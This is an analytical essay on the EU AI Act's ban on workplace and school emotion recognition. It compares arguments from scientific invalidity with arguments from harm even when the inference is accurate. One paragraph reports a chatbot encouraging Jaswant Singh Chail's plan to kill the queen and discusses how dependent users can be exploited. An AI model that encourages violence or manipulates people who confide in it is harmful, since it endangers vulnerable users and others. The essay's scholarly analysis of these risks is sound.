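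Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track its agents' emotions, but it may analyse its customers' voices, for example to help agents cope with angry callers. It may also analyse agents' emotions for "personal training purposes" if it does not share the results with HR staff and the results cannot affect the agents' assessment, promotion or working relationship.

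### Which argument explains which feature

The table shows how well each argument explains the main features of the rule.

| Feature | Invalidity argument | Harm-if-accurate argument |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption for accurate systems | Only if no system could ever work | Yes |
| Covers work and education | Yes, but not why the ban stops there | Yes |
| Does not cover police and borders | No | No |
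| Allows analysis of customers | Only where mistakes cost little | Only where customers can go elsewhere |
| Medical and safety exceptions | Partly | Mostly |
| Excludes written text | Weakly | Weakly |
| Allows training that managers cannot see | Mostly | Mostly |

#### Accurate systems

If lawmakers had been worried only about bad evidence, they could have let vendors apply for approval once they had good evidence. "Limited reliability" does not mean that emotion recognition can never work, so unequal power better explains why there is no such procedure. That inequality does not disappear when accuracy rises. A vendor with excellent results could not get round the ban by arguing that Recital 44 is out of date. Kolman cites legal scholars who say that a recital cannot narrow an article whose meaning is clear, so lawmakers would have to change the article.

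#### Work, education and the police

Scientific invalidity does not explain why the ban covers only workplaces and education, since a scowl is no better evidence of anger at a border crossing than in an office. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, argues that lawmakers committed a "dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle" by expressing serious doubts and then banning so little.

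The argument that inferring mental states can do harm even when it is accurate explains why lawmakers chose workplaces and education, since few workers or students can easily refuse. But a person under police questioning has even less freedom to refuse, and a traveller who walks away from a border interview may not get into the country. Parliament's version of the ban, which covered all four settings, fits both this argument and the one about scientific validity better.

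Court oversight of police might justify the different treatment in the final text, as might public security benefits that outweigh the harm, but Recital 44 includes neither argument. The leaked proposal suggests a simpler explanation, that national governments wanted to keep emotion recognition legal outside work and education.

Outsiders may also find it hard to check how well such systems perform. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* describes iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to build an AI lie detector for interviewing migrants, with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In September 2023 the Court of Justice refused to release documents about the project, citing commercial interests. The article adds that, under the Act, authorities need not tell people when they use emotion recognition to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

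#### Customers in the same call

Suppose a woman phones her insurance company after her house burns down. The same software could analyse both her voice and the claims handler's, but the ban protects only the handler. There is no scientific reason to think the software would be more accurate about the customer than about the handler.

The invalidity argument can still explain the difference where mistakes do little harm. If the software wrongly labels a caller as impatient, she may just get a quicker answer. But the Commission also says that a supermarket may use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, as long as it does not track employees and has "sufficient safeguards". Being wrongly suspected of robbery can seriously harm the customer.

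Customers usually have more choice than employees, so the argument that emotion inference can be harmful even when accurate applies differently to them. A shopper who knows about the cameras and dislikes them can use another shop. But a woman whose house has burnt down cannot change insurer before she claims, and an insurer that correctly detected her desperation could offer her less. The Act's separate bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people might apply, but among other conditions, the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

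#### Medicine and safety

These exceptions can be consistent with the invalidity argument, because how much validity a system needs depends on its use. An unreliable detector may be useful even where lives are at risk. If a false alarm stops a machine for five minutes, the company loses little, and a warning that is right one time in ten may be worth having. The detector would be dangerous only if the company relied on it in place of a guard rail. The CE mark also gives some assurance about medical devices, although the Commission does not require the mark for safety systems.

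The argument that accurate inference would harm people explains more of the ban's details. The exceptions allow uses meant to help the person monitored, and the rule against reusing the data keeps accurate readings out of appraisals. The argument also explains why the Commission will not allow burnout detection. Early detection might help some workers, but employers would learn something that many workers want to hide.

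Neither argument explains well why the definition excludes pain. An employer who correctly infers from a worker's posture that his back hurts has learnt something private that could get the worker fired. The ban does not protect the worker in this case, though other laws may.

#### Written text

Excluding text from the ban would make sense under the invalidity argument if text were much better evidence of emotion than faces. GPT-5's results with US service workers suggest that it sometimes is. But those workers had agreed to describe how they felt. No comparable evidence shows that an employer can reliably identify hidden anger in ordinary emails, and lawmakers did not claim in Recital 44 that employers can.

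Under the harm-if-accurate argument, better evidence that inference from text works would be a reason to include text in the ban. The best defence of the exclusion is that people can choose their words more easily than they can control their pulse, so text reveals less against their will. This defence is somewhat persuasive for a single careful email, much less so for months of messages that a claims handler must write for her job, and hardly at all if her employer can read what she tells a workplace AI assistant after a bad day.

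The exclusion therefore seems to follow more from the Act's definitions than from either argument. It can have odd results. The ban prohibits an employer from using the rhythm of a worker's typing to detect anger as the worker writes an email, but not from having a language model search the email's text for signs of anger.

#### Training

Both arguments support the allowance for training, because both mainly concern what an institution will do with an inference. If the software tells only the agent that she sounded irritated, she can ignore the inference if it is wrong, and no one else learns of it if it is right. The researchers who studied the South Korean call centre recommended much the same arrangement.

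The weakness of this allowance is that the employer still chooses and runs the system. The Commission mentions HR staff but does not expressly forbid sharing the results with a line manager, although it says the results must not affect the agent's assessment or promotion. An agent who doubts that the results will stay private has the same reason to hide her feelings as one whose manager sees the results daily. A court might also reject the allowance, because Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

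### Crime prediction and sexual orientation

Two neighbouring bans rest much less on scientific doubt. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI that assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. When Parliament proposed a broader version, it said such systems risked discrimination and violated human dignity and the presumption of innocence. The last two objections would apply even to an accurate system, because it would still treat people as suspects for something they had not done.

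The quality of the evidence does matter in the final wording on policing, however. Police may use AI to help assess a suspect if the human assessment already rests on verifiable facts that tie that person to a crime. The ban on emotion recognition has no similar exception, so a manager who already has good independent evidence that a worker is angry still may not use software to confirm it.

Article 5(1)(g) prohibits AI that uses biometric data to infer a person's race, sexual orientation or sex life, whether they belong to a trade union, or what they believe about politics, religion or philosophy. The Commission justifies the ban on grounds of dignity, privacy and discrimination, and does not question whether the inferences are accurate. Campaigners had raised concerns about both rights and accuracy in sorting people by biometric data. Access Now's *Amendments to the AI Act's treatment of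 biometric categorisation* (2022) warned of intrusive surveillance in settings where workers and students are already in a weak position, and that AI might misinterpret disabled people.

This ban also applies outside work and education. Under the Act, a shop may not use a camera to infer that a customer is gay, but it may use one to infer that the customer is angry. The harm-if-accurate argument can justify treating the two differently, since exposing someone's sexual orientation can have much worse and longer-lasting consequences than exposing a moment of anger. But an accurate reading of emotion could also seriously harm a customer whose distress makes them easy to exploit.

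### Budapest Bank and the delay to 2027

European regulators could act against emotion recognition before the AI Act existed. In 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had used AI to recognise employees' and customers' emotions from their voices. The authority held that this broke several principles of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

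The authority said the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. It also cited the joint opinion of the EDPB and EDPS to support its view that emotion recognition poses a high risk to fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same concern about unequal power in the AI Act's ban.

The decision went further than the ban because it protected customers and did not depend on a definition of biometric data. The authority treated information from the voice recordings as ordinary personal data. A regulator could therefore try to apply similar reasoning to software that analyses workers' emails, but it would have to show that the particular use broke the GDPR.

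Data-protection law matters more because the AI Act's other rules on emotion recognition will take effect well after the ban. Systems outside the ban, such as those that analyse customers or people at borders, count as high-risk, and their makers will have to meet requirements that include testing and accuracy. The ban has applied since February 2025, but those requirements now apply from December 2027, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. For nearly three years, then, the Act will have banned the insurance company from analysing its claims handlers but allowed it to analyse callers with a system that doesn't meet the high-risk standards.

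Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the definitions of biometric data and emotion recognition system have not changed, so the Commission's reason for excluding written text still applies. The amended Act also keeps a clause that lets member states give workers stronger protection against employers' use of AI. The Commission gives the example of a national law that removes the medical exception at work. A country could also use the clause to stop employers from inferring emotions from what workers write, but the clause does not cover customers.

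## The argument that the inferences are invalid

Campaigners attacked the science behind emotion recognition for years before EU lawmakers put similar doubts into Recital 44. Most of the campaigners wanted a much broader ban than the EU adopted. Whether invalidity can justify such a ban depends on whether they claim that current products fail, that a particular signal such as the face carries too little information, or that no machine could ever know what a person feels.

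### The campaigners and the scholars

In 2019 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, described emotion recognition as "built on markedly shaky foundations". Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, notes that the institute nevertheless recommended a ban only for high-stakes decisions, not for research or development. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, wanted a ban in federal law enforcement but thought the technology might have valuable uses that deserved more study.

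ARTICLE 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) calls for a ban on designing, developing, selling and using emotion recognition technology. The group, which campaigns for free expression, looked at 27 Chinese companies working on the technology for policing, driving and education. It found that the case for such products rested on three assumptions: that facial expressions are universal, that they reveal emotional states, and that the resulting inferences are reliable enough to base decisions on. ARTICLE 19 argues that scientists have discredited all three. It also rejects the reply that the products will improve, because it considers their foundations pseudoscientific and racist and their use incompatible with human rights.

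EPIC, an American privacy group, makes a similar argument in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024). It thinks that identifying emotions from outward signs is "likely impossible", so it asked the Dutch regulator to allow no exceptions to the EU ban, even for medicine or safety. On this view, a haulage company worried about tired drivers should limit their hours and use sensors that detect swerving.

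In 2022 Deborah Raji and colleagues described the "fallacy of AI functionality", the assumption that an AI system works and only needs to become fairer or safer. Sharma finds the same assumption in American guidance on hiring software, which addressed bias but not whether the software predicts what it is supposed to. An auditor who looked only for bias could approve the insurance company's wristbands if they were equally inaccurate for men and women.

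Building on Raji's work, Sharma uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems that are claimed to do something no AI could ever do. The usual examples include inferring emotion, criminality or sexual orientation from a face. Critics call these tasks impossible for different reasons. They say criminality is not a human trait, so there is nothing to detect. Sexual orientation is real, but they deny that anyone can map it onto facial features. Sharma takes these examples from other writers and does not try to prove that any of the tasks is impossible, so the paper is mainly evidence of how critics argue.

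### Why campaigners argue from failure

Outsiders can test whether a product fails without seeing its code or knowing how the people it assesses felt. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. ARTICLE 19 reports that the Chinese system Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players, and that Microsoft's system rated them as three times as angry. EPIC adds that such systems treat Black and white people differently even when their expressions are identical. If two people have the same expression and the software calls only the Black person angry, it is either wrong about at least one of them or using something other than the expression.

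Consumer law already forbids some of what vendors do. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in 2023 it warned companies not to claim that a product could do something no current AI can do. Sharma therefore sees the commission as a promising route to regulation without a new law from Congress. But the commission has no authority over police forces or, for the most part, insurers.

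Consumer law also has a gap that matters more to the claims handler. It protects people from false claims, but the wristband maker makes its claims to her employer. Suppose the maker honestly says that its score is only weakly related to how stressed people feel, and the insurance company buys the wristbands anyway. Nobody has been deceived, but the handler can still lose her promotion because of her score. Preventing that requires a rule about using the score as well as one about advertising it.

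The greatest political advantage of the invalidity argument may be that people can accept it without agreeing on what mental privacy is. A legislator who thinks employers are entitled to know how stressed their workers are can still object to a score that doesn't measure stress. An auditor can raise the same kind of objection. From 2007, a $900 million US programme called SPOT trained airport officers to look for signs of stress, fear and deception in travellers. Marda and Jakubowska note that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, questioned whether the techniques worked and called for less funding. The office didn't need to decide whether travellers have a right to conceal their fear.

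### Criti-hype

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on exaggerated claims about a technology and helps to spread them. Sharma accuses some opponents of emotion recognition of criti-hype. Sharma's main example is Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use the technology to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy.

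Sharma thinks such warnings backfire in two ways. They can lead to the wrong law, such as a ban on emotion recognition at protests that does nothing for job applicants or criminal suspects whom the software misjudges. They also support vendors' claims that the software works. A personnel manager who hears a senator say that software can spot a dissident in a crowd may conclude that it can spot a disloyal employee. Sharma would rather campaigners talked about the harm that faulty systems already do.

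This is a fair criticism of anyone who says today's products can read minds. It does not apply to the view that accurate mind-reading would be wrong if it became possible, or to EPIC's statement that harms to privacy and autonomy exist whether or not a product works. Sharma also offers little evidence that warnings like Merkley's have increased sales.

Dismissing these inferences too confidently can also do harm. Language models have done well at estimating the feelings people describe in writing, so a campaigner who assures workers that no software can tell how they feel is giving them bad advice about what to type into a workplace chatbot. If the software turns out to work in some setting, employers may stop listening to the campaigner about the settings where it doesn't.

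### Current products fail

This is the easiest claim to support, but evidence about a product in one place may not apply in another. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica tested a microphone system that American schools were using to detect aggression. According to EPIC, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. Its developers had trained it in a Dutch pub district. In *Emotional privacy*, Prégent (2026) says that Sound Intelligence, a leading maker of such detectors, tested its system at 11 places in the Dutch city of Groningen, where police and railway companies reportedly considered it indispensable. Customer satisfaction is weak evidence that a detector is accurate, but a system that is useless in a school canteen could plausibly be useful outside a pub at midnight.

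A vendor could rebut the claim of invalidity, but only for one use at a time. Like the maker of a face-based detector, the insurance company's supplier would need confidential reports from people in similar jobs, and it would have to publish the wristband's false alarm rate. It would also need evidence that the score helps predict whether a person can lead a team. Favorable results would answer the objection for choosing team leaders, but not for deciding whom to dismiss.

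The failure of current products is a poor reason for ARTICLE 19's proposed ban on development, because companies find out whether a product can be made to work by developing and testing it.

### The signal cannot carry the information

Some inferences would fail however good the software was. Suppose that every pattern of heartbeats is exactly as common among stressed workers as among calm ones. Then P(E|S) equals P(E|not S) for every pattern E, where S means that the worker is stressed. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the worker is stressed stays at the base rate after the employer observes E, because the heartbeat contains no information about stress.

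Few real signals are this uninformative. Angry people scowl somewhat more often than others, and heart-rate variability has some connection with stress. Defenders of a ban therefore need to show something weaker, that even the best possible use of the signal would provide too little information for the decision at hand. Their case is strongest when people in different states produce the same signal, as when the handler hides her anger behind the pleasant expression she has on a good day.

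The claim that the inferences are invalid also has to be made separately for each signal. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Saif Mohammad finds a substantial body of work on what language reveals about the mind but little credible evidence that facial expressions are connected to internal emotions, which overstates the case against facial expressions.

To refute the claim for faces, a vendor would need a system that predicted honest self-reports well from the face alone, in ordinary settings and for people who were not in its training data. The system would also have to predict them better than one given only information about the situation. Most vendors will probably avoid this test by adding more signals. Prégent, for example, describes a platform called Kopernica that uses cameras and microphones to track more than 790 points on the body.

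### No machine could know the state

Marda and Jakubowska make the boldest claim, that emotion recognition systems "by definition, will never do what they claim to do", so training them for longer is pointless. If no outward sign can reveal people's true inner feelings, this argument works against a vendor who promises to reveal them. But a vendor who promises only to estimate how a worker would answer a question about stress is promising something different.

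Mohammad suggests that the more ambitious task is impossible, because even access to every electrical signal in the brain would not capture a person's full emotional experience. But Mohammad also points out that people cannot fully determine one another's emotions, or even their own, and still infer them well enough to live together. The ethics sheet therefore recommends that developers stop claiming to determine anyone's emotional state and say instead that their systems capture, at best, what a person is trying to convey or what others perceive. Mohammad does not conclude that nobody should build these systems, and says they could, for instance, help patients track their moods, because people remember poorly how they felt last week.

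A newer argument tries to derive a limit from the mathematics of measurement. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, imagines many people reading the same message and each choosing a label for the emotion in it. Let θ<sub>c</sub> be the share of all possible readers who would choose label c. One measure of how ambiguous the message is would be

D = 1 − Σθ<sub>c</sub>²

which is the chance that two readers picked at random would choose different labels. If half of all readers would say "confused" and half "disappointed", D is 0.5, and asking more readers will never bring it down to zero. Inoshita calls this ambiguity irreducible. Small groups of readers also tend to understate it. In this example, five readers would give an average value of 0.4. Software that labels the message "confused" with high confidence has therefore hidden the ambiguity without resolving it.

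Inoshita then adds the moral premise that if a system cannot, even in principle, recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as authoritative. For example, a kitchen scale marked in grams cannot settle a dispute about half a gram. Since the person who has the emotion knows the most about its context, she should have the final say over what it means. Inoshita calls this affective sovereignty, a term from earlier work by another researcher.

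One objection is that people also misunderstand their own feelings, especially if emotions are constructed and there is no fixed inner fact to observe. Inoshita replies that a person has authority on her own feelings, even when she is wrong about them, because she is the one who has to make sense of them and take responsibility for them.

The mathematics does not support the moral conclusion, attractive as it is. D measures how much readers disagree, not what the writer felt. Readers can all agree and still be wrong, as they might be about the close-up of Serena Williams. D would then be zero, and Inoshita allows that a system may have some limited authority when this kind of ambiguity is negligible. The argument would therefore protect Williams least if everyone misread her in the same way.

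The ambiguity will remain, but researchers can measure it as precisely as they like by asking more readers. Even with a small group, they can correct the average understatement by multiplying the result by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of readers. For five readers, that turns 0.4 back into 0.5. Any single estimate from five readers would still be unreliable, as Inoshita stresses, but a larger budget for readers would fix that. The paper does not show that emotion labels have a limit like the kitchen scale's, which more weighing would not remove.

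Inoshita proposes that people should be able to see, correct and reject a system's inferences about their emotions, but does not call for a ban. This would help the claims handler who felt well all day and scored 85, but it would do much less for her colleague, whose score was correct and who could get rid of it only by lying.

No experiment could refute the claim that machines will never capture a person's complete emotional experience, because nobody has a complete record to compare with the output. But an insurance company doesn't need anything so complete. The claim that no machine could infer something more limited, such as whether a worker would privately say she was stressed today, can be tested. It would be refuted if a machine repeatedly predicted such reports correctly, including for people who looked calm. Before anyone could test inferences of "criminality", somebody would have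 to show that the trait exists.

### What happens when the products improve

Prégent raises the main objection to relying on invalidity, which is that "fully functional" emotion recognition does not exist yet but may arrive soon. If it does, regulators will need other reasons to restrict the technology, because the AI Act's reasons mostly concern unreliability and the handling of data. Prégent's thesis sets out to provide those other reasons. The objection gives too little weight to Recital 44's point about unequal power, but it is a serious problem for anyone who has argued only that the technology doesn't work.

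One reply is that the ban should end if the inferences become valid. A campaigner who finds that unacceptable must already have some other objection to the technology. Another reply is that a law stays in force even when the reason for it no longer holds. That protects the ban only for a time, because vendors with good results would have a strong case for changing the law.

### More data in the name of accuracy

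A company that is told its system is inaccurate may respond by collecting more data. Prégent explains that developers are drawn to physiological signals partly because people cannot easily control them, which makes feelings harder to hide. An interviewee told Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that measuring muscle tremors, heart rate and blood pressure makes recognition "more accurate and objective". ARTICLE 19 found that Chinese police were willing to share their data with companies to improve the companies' algorithms. It also describes a paper from the Hubei Police Academy that proposed a database of videos of criminals before and after their crimes, to train software to recognise dangerous people.

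Lawmakers can partly prevent this by requiring companies to prove on volunteers that their systems work before any employer may use them. Workers would then not have to supply data to improve a faulty product. But this does not work for systems that must learn each person's patterns, like some of the call-centre models, because their accuracy depends on monitoring the people the law is supposed to protect.

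### Weak evidence that people already accept

Employers rely on hunches and handshakes, but also on formal tests with poor evidence behind them. Mohammad's example is the Myers-Briggs test, which some employers use in hiring. Psychologists criticise it because people often get a different result when they retake it. There is little evidence for basing hiring decisions on personality, even when the information about it is accurate. Ground truth is also missing in areas other than emotion. Prégent points out that software for parole decisions can learn only from prisoners whom the authorities released, since nobody can know what the others would have done.

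People may also make these judgments less accurately than machines do. In a 2013 trial at Bucharest airport, an automated interviewer called AVATAR reportedly identified 85% of impostors, compared with 67% for border officers, and wrongly accused far fewer innocent people. One trial proves little, but a case for banning a machine because of its errors should consider whether the people deciding instead would make more.

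Campaigners could answer that consistency requires banning more practices. They can point to the scale on which companies can use such products, and to how hard it is for people to contest a reading of their own emotions. ARTICLE 19 found that Chinese research and security papers often blame false alarms on people faking their emotions. A released prisoner can at least show that he has not reoffended, but nothing the handler says can clear her if her denial counts as further evidence of deceit.

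These are good reasons to be stricter with emotion recognition than with a handshake, but not to be stricter than with a personality test that thousands of employers use and applicants cannot check.

### Expressions and feelings

Some researchers object that critics have misdescribed their work. In 1996 Michael Lyons and two colleagues created JAFFE, a collection of photographs in which ten Japanese women posed facial expressions. Sixty observers rated each picture, and the team compared the ratings with a mathematical model of vision. The scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen later presented JAFFE as an attempt to teach machines to recognise emotions. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) answers that the team studied how expressions look to observers and never claimed that the pictures showed felt emotions. He had warned in 2007 that classifying such pictures is a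 different problem from recognising emotions.

Lyons is right that the invalidity argument does not apply to his study. If the question is how a face looks to observers, their ratings are the right ground truth. But he concedes that uninformed users of the pictures might take the labels to describe emotions, and a company that trained an anger detector on the pictures would be making that mistake.

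Vendors can use the same distinction to argue that the law does not cover them. EPIC cites Retorio, whose software coaches customer-service staff. Retorio says that the AI Act does not apply because the software is simply "checking facial expressions". EPIC calls this a loophole, because the software also suggests what emotion other people might see in the employee's expression. A prediction of what customers will see in a face may well be valid, and if Retorio's is, the invalidity argument gives no reason to ban it. The argument would apply again if a manager took a low score to mean that the employee was unhappy. To prevent that, a law has to cover the conclusions employers draw as well as how vendors describe their software.

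### Who should have to prove what

Angelina Wang and colleagues have argued that systems that predict individuals' futures to make decisions about them should be "presumptively illegitimate", and that developers should have to show why theirs is an exception. In 2024 a group of Democrats in Congress took a similar approach to predictive policing. Sharma reports that they asked the Justice Department to stop funding it unless there was proof that it did not discriminate and met standards for effectiveness and accuracy.

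The same rule makes sense for mental-state inference in the workplace, because the vendor knows how its product works, can pay for a trial and profits from sales. An independent body should run or check the trial, because a vendor that chooses its own ground truth can make almost any product look good. Waiting for a trial means that a useful product reaches employers later. The delay matters little if the product is used to choose team leaders, but it could matter a great deal if the product might warn a doctor that a patient is in danger.

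People who argue that a ban should be permanent because inferring mental states is impossible need evidence about the limits of the signal or about the mental state itself. So far, they have offered much more evidence that products fail.

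## The argument that accurate inferences would do harm

The harm-if-accurate argument assumes that the inference is accurate, so it needs no evidence that a signal is uninformative. Suppose the claims handler whose marriage is ending has a correct stress score of 85, and good trials support every conclusion his manager draws from it. He might still complain that the manager found out at all, that he lost a promotion because of the score, that the company could use it to pressure him, or that he now spends his working day acting calm. Better technology would affect each complaint differently.

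### Exposure

For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each. They recruited people who knew about workplace monitoring in general, to avoid attracting only those worried about emotion AI. Six knew that their employers used software to infer their emotions or other inner states. The other nine knew of no such software, so the researchers asked them to imagine that their existing monitoring, such as a video camera, could do this. The interviews can show how a harm happens, though 15 are too few to estimate how common it is.

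One of the six, a healthcare aide, described a colleague who had not told their employer she was pregnant. The pregnancy was affecting her mood, and when the employer raised her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients, she felt forced to reveal it as the explanation. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The story is second-hand and nobody tested the software, but its reading of her mood seems to have been accurate. If it had been wrong, she might have denied it instead of revealing her pregnancy.

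Exposure wrongs a person as soon as someone learns what that person chose not to tell them. Even if the handler's manager responds kindly to the score, he has still found out about a private crisis. Positive feelings can be private too. A schoolteacher in the interviews objected to software showing that she enjoyed her work. A social worker said of her emotions, "That's mine. I don't need someone monitoring that." She did not object to staff surveys that asked how she felt, because she could decide what to answer.

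Strictly speaking, the wrong occurs when another person learns someone's mental state. Higher accuracy makes this exposure worse, since a false reading reveals nothing true. But a wristband that calculated a score and deleted it unread would expose nothing, so anyone who wants to ban the calculation itself needs a further reason, for instance that companies keep the results and managers ask to see them.

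### Punishment and exclusion

When a manager punishes someone for a feeling, such as by denying them a promotion, the wrong lies in how the manager uses the inference. More accurate inferences shift this harm from people who never had the feeling to people who did.

That is an improvement only if the feeling is a good reason for the decision. A call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues about a performance review that drew partly on video-based emotion tracking. The software indicated that a co-worker was dissatisfied with the job, and managers began to doubt that the co-worker was "up to the role". The co-worker may well have been dissatisfied, but plenty of people do good work in jobs they dislike. An immigration officer feared that such software would identify officers who privately disagreed with changes at their agency. An accurate detector would be much more useful than a poor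 one to an employer who wanted to remove dissenters.

A correct reading of someone's feelings can also lead to a wrong explanation of them. One participant, an insurance claims adjuster, pointed out that his feelings at work often have causes outside it, such as bad news about a relative.

Some exclusions are fair. A production team leader in the same study thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery. Few people would defend a coach driver's right to hide exhaustion from the company. So the argument cannot be that employers must never act on a true inference about a worker's state.

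A law that restricted only the use of the inference would be hard to enforce, because a manager who knows about the handler's stress cannot stop knowing it and can always give another reason for passing him over. American law addresses a similar problem in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which forbids employers to use genetic information in employment decisions and, with some exceptions, to request or buy it. Genetic tests can be very accurate, and an employer who pays for health insurance might find them useful, which is part of the reason for keeping the results from employers. By the same reasoning, a legislature could ban an inference that is harmless in itself because it could not police its use.

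### Manipulation

Accuracy matters most when somebody wants to exploit a weakness. Consider the woman who phones her insurer after her house burns down, with invented figures. A fair settlement is €20,000, but a desperate claimant would accept €15,000. Anyone else would reject the low offer and begin a dispute that costs the insurer €10,000 on top of the fair settlement. If *p* is the probability that a caller whom the software labels desperate really is desperate, the insurer's average gain from making her the low offer is

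5,000*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*)

The insurer gains on average only if the software is right more than two-thirds of the time. With software that is right 24% of the time, it would lose €6,400 per labelled caller and would soon give up. At 70% it would gain €500, and at 90% it would gain €3,500. Poor accuracy protects the claimant because it makes exploiting her unprofitable.

The wrong lies in how the insurer uses the reading, which could instead prompt an emergency payment. But the claimant sees only an offer and cannot know that a calmer caller would have got a better one, so a law that relied on her complaint would rarely catch the insurer.

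A chatbot could do something similar over months. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that people who depend emotionally on a chatbot are easier to exploit, and that telling them they are talking to a machine may not help, because some evidence suggests that such labels increase trust. In one of Krook's cases, a chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail in his plan to kill the British queen. Such cases show that chatbots can influence people who confide in them. They are weaker evidence that a system will infer a hidden weakness and choose its words to fit, since a chatbot that agrees with everybody could have done the same damage without inferring anything.

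### Self-censorship

The remaining harm can happen before anybody acts on an inference. A teacher in the study by Roemmich and colleagues taught remotely while software analysed her face and voice for her performance metrics. She disagreed with some automated lesson plans and worried that it showed, so she lowered her voice and tried to control her expressions. When a customer-service worker didn't sound cheerful enough, she got an automated prompt: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She found being monitored exhausting.

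*Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), an article by Andalibi in Interactions magazine, describes similar complaints from 14 American job-seekers whose interviews had used emotion AI. They worried about having to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural but might score well with the system. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-powered emotional surveillance can threaten personal autonomy and democracy* describes pressure on monitored students to be attentive or at least to "pretend".

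In the survey of 395 US adults by Corvite and colleagues, only 7.6% said they would change how they behaved or felt at work to suit such a system, and 3.5% said they would refuse it, for instance by quitting. These figures probably understate both responses, because the researchers asked open-ended questions about benefits and risks and counted only people who happened to mention what they would do. Participants had also just rated 28 scenarios, many describing helpful purposes such as the early diagnosis of mental illness, yet 32% could name no benefit to themselves.

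Self-censorship depends on what people believe about a system, so even a wristband that measures nothing can cause it. The wrong is the monitoring itself, or the threat of consequences that makes people care about being monitored. Secret monitoring would avoid this harm but leave people more exposed, because they would not know to hide anything.

Accuracy still changes what people have to do. Workers can get a good reading from a crude system by smiling. If a system could detect that the smile was fake, they could protect themselves only by changing how they feel, which some employers already want them to do. The monitored teacher said her district told teachers how they ought to feel about their lesson plans and warned them that they might not be rehired. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Affective AI Safety* that people who police themselves this way for long enough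 may become estranged from their own emotions. This is plausible, but their paper classifies possible harms and does not measure this one.

### Mental privacy and freedom of thought

Several writers have tried to turn these complaints into rights. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four, including mental privacy and cognitive liberty. Mental privacy would protect people against unauthorised access to information from their brains. Cognitive liberty would let them decide whether to use neurotechnology (devices that record or alter nervous system activity) and refuse to have it forced on them.

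It is odd to single out brain data, because the handler would object equally if his manager learned about his marriage from an electrode, his pulse or an email. In 2024 Ienca, Patrick Magee and Nita Farahany proposed a wider category, "cognitive biometric data", which adds measurements such as heart rate and eye movements when they can be used to infer mental states.

In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Farahany defines cognitive liberty as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, and treats mental privacy as one part of it. She thinks other interests can outweigh mental privacy, and accepts that a company may monitor drivers for fatigue because tired drivers kill people. Her account supports strong limits on employers, but not a ban on every accurate inference.

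Jan Christoph Bublitz is more useful on manipulation. He and Reinhard Merkel argued for a right to mental self-determination in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), and distinguished two ways of changing a mind. Direct interventions, such as slipping someone a drug, bypass the person's own thinking. Indirect ones, such as an argument or an advertisement, reach the mind through the senses, which gives the person some chance to resist. A low offer to a desperate claimant is indirect, and people normally have to tolerate attempts to persuade them. But the detector lets the insurer pick the moment when her resistance is weakest. Bublitz has since criticised campaigns for new "neurorights" and would prefer to develop existing rights such as freedom of thought.

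Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects that freedom. In *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017), the barrister Susie Alegre divided it into a right not to reveal one's thoughts, a right not to have them manipulated and a right not to be penalised for them. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, included all three in his 2021 report to the General Assembly and added a fourth element, an environment that enables free thought. These four elements correspond closely to the claims handler's four complaints.

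Basing the argument on freedom of thought is attractive because international law treats that freedom as absolute, whereas governments may limit privacy for a good enough reason. It therefore matters what counts as a thought. If stress and tiredness count, a government could never require bus drivers to wear a fatigue monitor, however many lives it saved. If they don't, a worker who objects to being monitored has to rely on privacy, and a company or government can argue that other interests outweigh it.

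Freedom of thought is a strong reason to ban AI from inferring beliefs and political dissent, even accurately. An immigration officer's disagreement with a policy is plainly a thought, while worry about a marriage is less clearly one and a raised pulse is not one at all. For most emotions, privacy is therefore a safer basis for a ban, and it also better explains exceptions for medicine and safety.

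### Laws that apply whether or not the inference is right

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain data in its constitution, through an amendment that requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset that records brain signals and sued its maker, Emotiv, for storing his data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data. The outcome did not depend on whether the headset could read his mind.

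Four US states had passed laws on neural data by late 2025, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’*. Colorado and California acted first, in 2024, by adding neural data to the sensitive categories in their consumer-privacy laws. Both laws define it as information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, but they differ in ways that matter a great deal to workers.

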